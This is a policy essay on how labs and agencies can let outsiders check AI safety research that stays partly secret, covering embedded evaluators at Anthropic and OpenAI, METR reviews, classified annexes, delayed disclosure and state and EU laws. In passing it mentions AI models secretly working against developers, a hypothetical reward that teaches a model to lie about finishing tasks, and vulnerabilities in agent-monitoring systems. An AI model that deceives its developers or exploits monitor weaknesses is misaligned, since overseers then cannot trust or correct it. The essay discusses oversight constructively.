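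Inspectors general also work for the administration they investigate. In 2019 the intelligence agencies' inspector general judged a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine to be credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence at first kept it from Congress on the advice of Justice Department lawyers. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, including the Pentagon's. A judge later ruled that he had broken the law but did not reinstate them.

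Congress may soon scrutinize AI companies more closely. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026, and *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that incoming committee chairs have promised investigations. Some chairs are also lobbying against a single AI panel because it would reduce their committees' power. Without a single panel, classified AI work at a lab could come before the armed services, intelligence, energy and commerce committees, and none of them might see all of it.

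Committees have worked well when they knew where to look. Senator Glenn learned about unsafe bombs because he happened to visit Sandia, and lawmakers asked about CAISI's missing reports because the center had once published them. A committee with clearances can demand nearly any test result from a defense-linked lab, but its staff first need a reason to suspect that the result exists. Staff now often get that reason from outside researchers and reporters, who would know less if more of the work were secret.

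## Ways to check safety research that cannot be fully published

Besides publishing a safety finding in full or classifying it, labs and agencies can show it to a few outsiders, publish a summary, or publish everything later. Labs already use some of these arrangements to protect company secrets, and agencies could adapt them to protect government secrets.

| Arrangement | Who sees the evidence | Who may publish a dissent | Who pays | How it can fail |
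|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside review of an unredacted report | A few reviewers under a confidentiality agreement | The reviewers, within that agreement | Often the reviewers' donors | The lab leaves something out of the report |
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders working inside the lab | The evaluators, if their contract allows it | Donors or the lab | The lab picks the evaluators and limits what they see |
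| Federally funded research centers | Cleared staff at the centers | Probably nobody without an agency's approval | The government | The centers depend on the agencies they check |
| Public summary with a classified annex | Cleared readers see everything, the public sees the summary | The authors, if officials clear the text | Usually the government | The summary sounds more certain than the annex |
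| Delayed release | A few people at first, then everyone | Anyone, after the release date | Nobody has to | Someone keeps postponing the date |

### Reading the unredacted report

METR, which has judged the redactions in Anthropic's risk reports, sometimes sees material beyond the unredacted reports. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) drew on a draft of an internal Anthropic review and on the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tries to say which of its conclusions depend on evidence that isn't public, so readers know which ones they have to take on trust.

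Reviewers can also improve the report. Anthropic's 2025 pilot report and METR's review of it both went through several revisions as the two organizations discussed them. A lab could use such discussions to soften criticism, so a record of what changed is useful. For the report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR published reviews of both the February and March versions, with an appendix on how its two reviews differed.

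A lab takes some risk when it shows its secrets to people who also work with its competitors. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which restrict what METR's own staff can see. These levels resemble the government's need-to-know rule, but METR can apply them without waiting months for clearances.

Reviewers who only read a report can miss whatever the lab left out or didn't know. In March 2026 METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. A reviewer who only read about those systems might not have found these vulnerabilities.

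### Evaluators inside the labs

Outside evaluators have usually tested a finished model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, since the Hugging Face break-in happened much earlier in development. Apollo, which studies whether models secretly work against their developers, adds that much of the risk depends on a company's monitors and procedures, which evaluators can't assess by testing the model alone.

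In September 2026 Dario Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same for his company. Anthropic first chose the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work. Anthropic pays Accenture, although it thinks pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* describes an open letter from a group of evaluators arguing that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the labs they assess. Accenture wouldn't meet that standard, because it has run a joint business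 group with Anthropic since December 2025.

Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more convincing. On October 15 the company announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access as its own risk assessment teams. According to *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report carried by NDTV, Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can object to them publicly without revealing what they cover. Reuters had reported earlier that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what evaluators could publish, so these terms may be the result of hard bargaining.

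Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic plans three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in that tier while it reviews the chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August risk report. Even METR can't see customer data, legally privileged material or, in most cases, the models' architecture. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* says Anthropic fears leaks of the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. It adds that METR's embedded team can't share its work even with METR colleagues on other projects with Anthropic.

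Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, though it admits the comparison is imperfect. Bank examiners can demand changes, but they keep most of what they find confidential. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved findings from its supervisors that depositors hadn't known about, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. METR can't demand changes, but its right to publish could make a problem harder to ignore.

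OpenAI's program, announced on November 16, includes four groups of evaluators. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models secretly work against the company. METR will look for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce, a research lab, will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. The interpretability company Goodfire will help monitor and debug training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that evaluators can get source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training, depending on their task.

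This falls short of Altman's promise of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety group Nightingale, pointed out that none of the four can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to its staff. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often gets to approve individual members of the research teams. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower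 than METR had proposed in October.

Apollo's publication rules, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, are fairly good as written. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because the conclusion is unfavorable. Apollo can then explain how the cuts affect its report. If an engineer told Apollo that a monitor was switched off for a week, Apollo could publish that only after OpenAI formally confirmed it or Apollo found independent evidence. If OpenAI refused to confirm it, Apollo could report the refusal, so readers would at least learn that there was something to ask about.

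Employees may still be afraid to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive company information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak up, and that fear would make any evaluator's job harder.

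These programs probably won't reveal much about military deployments. A government customer's prompts and outputs would presumably count as customer data, which METR can't see at Anthropic, and OpenAI's first assessments focus on training and internal use. The programs could still help indirectly by finding faults in the commercial model before anyone sees them on a classified network.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) also proposes a format that might work for secret systems, in which evaluators try to confirm or refute the developer's specific safety claims. One claim Apollo is checking at OpenAI is that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use. With a classified model, cleared evaluators could publish whether each claim held up, failed or could not be checked, and keep the evidence secret. Readers would learn less than from a full report, but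 a lab would have trouble calling its system safe if four of its ten claims had failed.

### Federally funded research centers

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), written by Mingyan Liu and published by the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, includes a proposal for the classified hacking benchmark set up by Executive Order 14409. Liu objects that the director of the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside the program can catch mistakes.

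She would have the Pentagon name qualified federally funded research and development centers as outside assessors. Universities and nonprofits run these centers for the government under long-term agreements. Her candidates are MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, and centers run by MITRE and the Institute for Defense Analyses. They already have secure buildings and technical staff with security clearances. The government would still make the final decision. The process would resemble FedRAMP, the program that approves cloud services for federal use.

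Under FedRAMP, cloud companies pay their own assessors. Liu's centers would get no money from the developers whose models they assess, and their agreements restrict outside work, which is an advantage over Accenture's arrangement with Anthropic.

But the centers depend on the government instead. The NSA sponsors the Institute for Defense Analyses center that Liu names, which has done research for the agency for decades. Its staff would know a lot about hacking, but they would be checking their main customer. The other three depend heavily on the Pentagon, which includes the NSA. A center with a different sponsor, perhaps one of the Department of Energy's laboratories, would have less reason to be lenient.

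The centers could still try every task with a known solution to find the broken ones, compare scores from separate test runs, and look for shortcuts that let weak models pass. They would have more time than the five cleared reviewers of the Skipjack cipher, who had about a month. Extra checks would take time, and the government has a model for only 30 days before its early release, but the centers could avoid much of the delay by checking the benchmark before any model arrives.

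Liu also wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology to publish criteria for the "trusted partners" who get models early. Outsiders could then debate the criteria without seeing any classified test. For the benchmark, the centers could similarly publish how many tasks they checked, how many were faulty, and whether any assessor disagreed with the NSA's decision. Publishing this would not show anyone how to break into a computer.

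### A public summary with a classified annex

An agency can publish its main conclusions and put the details in an annex that only people with security clearance can read, much as the Drell panel did with its report on nuclear weapons. For example, it might report publicly that a military AI model often gave false answers about its sources, and put the failure rates, the prompts and the system's name in the annex.

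When officials prepare a public version of a secret report, they may remove the doubts along with the secrets. In October 2002, American intelligence agencies prepared a classified estimate of Iraq's weapons programs and a public version of it. The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that the public version left out many of the caveats and didn't name the agencies that disagreed. The public version also didn't mention the Air Force's dissent about the purpose of Iraq's drones. Members of Congress could read the classified estimate, but the public had only the more confident version.

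An agency could reduce this risk by having the same people write the summary and the annex, and sign a statement that the summary represents the annex fairly. Anyone who dissented in the annex should be able to add a sentence to the summary saying so. Officials would still have to clear that sentence for release, but they would find it much harder to justify classifying "two of the seven reviewers disagreed" than a list of working attacks.

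### Release after a delay

Many dangerous details become less dangerous with time. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. If the company fixes it in time, the team waits another 30 days so that users can install the repair. The deadline gives the company a reason to hurry, and because it is the same for everyone, nobody has to bargain over each flaw.

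AI labs have begun to adopt parts of this practice. Anthropic gave outside cryptographers two weeks with its lattice papers. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI wants time to fix what its assessors find before they publish. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a section on "responsible disclosure periods".

A release date is much less useful if someone can keep postponing it. In 1992 Congress ordered the government to release its records on President Kennedy's assassination within 25 years, unless the president certified that a particular release would do harm. When the deadline came in 2017, Trump and then Biden repeatedly postponed part of the release, and the government released most of the remaining files only in 2025. Labs and agencies should therefore agree on a release date before they know the research results,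 and make extensions rare and public.

### Keeping alignment public and capabilities secret

A more ambitious proposal would remove much of the need for these arrangements. *Private Capabilities, Public Alignment*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, says governments should publish their alignment methods, including code, training procedures and tests, but keep secret the methods that make models more powerful. According to the essay, if the United States invents a better way to detect deception, it loses nothing by sharing it with a rival, because the method won't help the rival train a bigger model, and sharing it makes both countries less likely to lose control of a system.

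The essay argues that agencies will probably resist, so it calls for legislatures to require publication, an independent body to decide what counts as alignment, and international inspectors to check compliance, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does for nuclear material.

A model that reliably obeys is more useful to an army as much as to a customer, so the essay goes too far in claiming that alignment methods "don't help you win wars or build better products." It concedes that some methods improve both safety and capability, and suggests removing the details that help with capability where possible and accepting a small loss where it isn't.

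Even the tools that the essay considers mostly safe can serve both purposes. It lists interpretability tools among them, but Goodfire will use such tools at OpenAI to find problems in training runs, which could easily improve the training too. Similarly, a good test of whether a model follows long instructions shows a developer both where the model is disobedient and where it is not very capable.

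It's easier to decide which parts of a paper are safe to publish than to decide whether the whole paper is. Suppose a lab finds that one way of rewarding a model for finishing tasks teaches it to lie about having finished them. The paper has a finding (this kind of reward encourages lying), a measurement (how often the model lied), a remedy, and the training setup, which includes the tasks and the settings that made the model good at its job. The setup would be the most valuable part to a rival. The lab could publish the other parts and repeat the experiment on a small open model, so that outsiders can check the result without seeing the original setup.

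This won't always work, because some faults appear only in very large models and some remedies are themselves valuable training methods. Somebody would have to decide those cases one at a time. An independent body would probably be too slow to review every paper, since labs produce results weekly, but it could rule on the few that a lab and an agency disagree about.

### What disclosure laws require

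Several laws now push labs to publish, though defense work may make them more secretive. These laws cover the commercial models that most military versions come from, but they don't give outsiders access to classified work.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their risk assessments and the role of outside evaluators. Developers may redact what they must to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as they can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, but the public has no right to see those reports.

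The law also says that "lawful activity of the federal government" doesn't count as a catastrophic risk. So if the Pentagon lawfully used a model in a way that could kill many people, the developer wouldn't have to assess that use, though it would still have to assess the danger of the model escaping its control.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. The legislature's 2025 version let developers redact information that federal law controls, which would include anything classified. Amendments in 2026 brought the act much closer to California's law, and the final version appears to allow similar redactions. Illinois adds outside audits, which could show whether a company follows its own safety plan on commercial models. But a state can't grant federal clearances, so an auditor without one couldn't examine a classified deployment.

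The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Much of this information goes to officials, who must keep it confidential. Under a voluntary code of practice, companies also publish summaries of their safety reports where that helps to assess or reduce the risks. The act exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A version of ChatGPT built only for the Pentagon would be exempt, but the model OpenAI sells in Europe is covered even if the Pentagon uses it too.

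If an agency asks a lab to keep quiet about a commercial model, the lab can answer that these laws require it to publish its risk assessment and limit what it may leave out. The agency might reply that national security justifies a redaction, but in California the lab would then have to disclose that it had redacted something and, if possible, explain the redaction.

The White House accord that AI companies signed in September 2026 is much weaker. It is voluntary and encourages each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". OpenAI says its November program supports its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz noticed that it didn't mention Altman's earlier promise, and worried that the company was retreating to an easier standard. The accord has probably made it more embarrassing for a lab to have no outside evaluator, but a company can apparently honor it while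 choosing which employees the evaluators meet.

### What a written rule could say

None of these laws tells an agency when it may restrict a lab's safety research. NSDD-189 protects some federally funded research, but not research that companies pay for themselves. A defense contract could fill the gap with terms like these:

1. The company may publish safety findings about any model it sells to the public without asking the agency, as long as it reached them without classified or controlled information.
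2. If a finding would also help someone attack a system the agency runs, the company gives the agency 30 days' notice.
3. An official who wants to restrict a finding must identify the passage and explain in writing what harm it would do. Embarrassment is not a reason.
4. The restriction ends after 90 days. A more senior official may renew it once.
5. The company, or the researcher who made the finding, may appeal to someone outside the program. If nobody decides within 14 days, the company may publish.
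6. The company may always say that a restriction exists, and the agency publishes the number of restrictions each year.

The labs could probably negotiate such terms, because the Pentagon has used flexible prototype agreements with at least some of them. The main change from the Pentagon's standard clause is that the company can go ahead if an official does nothing, instead of having to keep waiting for approval.

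An agency would have a serious objection to the time limit. If an isolated military network took a year to update, the company could publish an attack after six months, while the network was still vulnerable. The contract could let the agency withhold the working details until the update, but not the fact that the weakness exists. Enemies can study the commercial model too, and might find the same weakness without any paper. The deadline would also give the agency a reason to update faster.

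Labs could avoid some arguments about whether a finding came from the commercial model by keeping dated records of their tests. For example, a test record from March that shows a fault is good evidence that the lab didn't learn about it from a secret project that began in June.

These terms wouldn't help if the company chose to stay silent to please its customer. The contract could let researchers publish if their employer has no commercial reason to refuse, but most companies would reject such a clause, and a determined manager could always find a commercial reason. The disclosure laws and embedded evaluators offer more protection because they give someone other than the company's sales staff a say in what the public learns.
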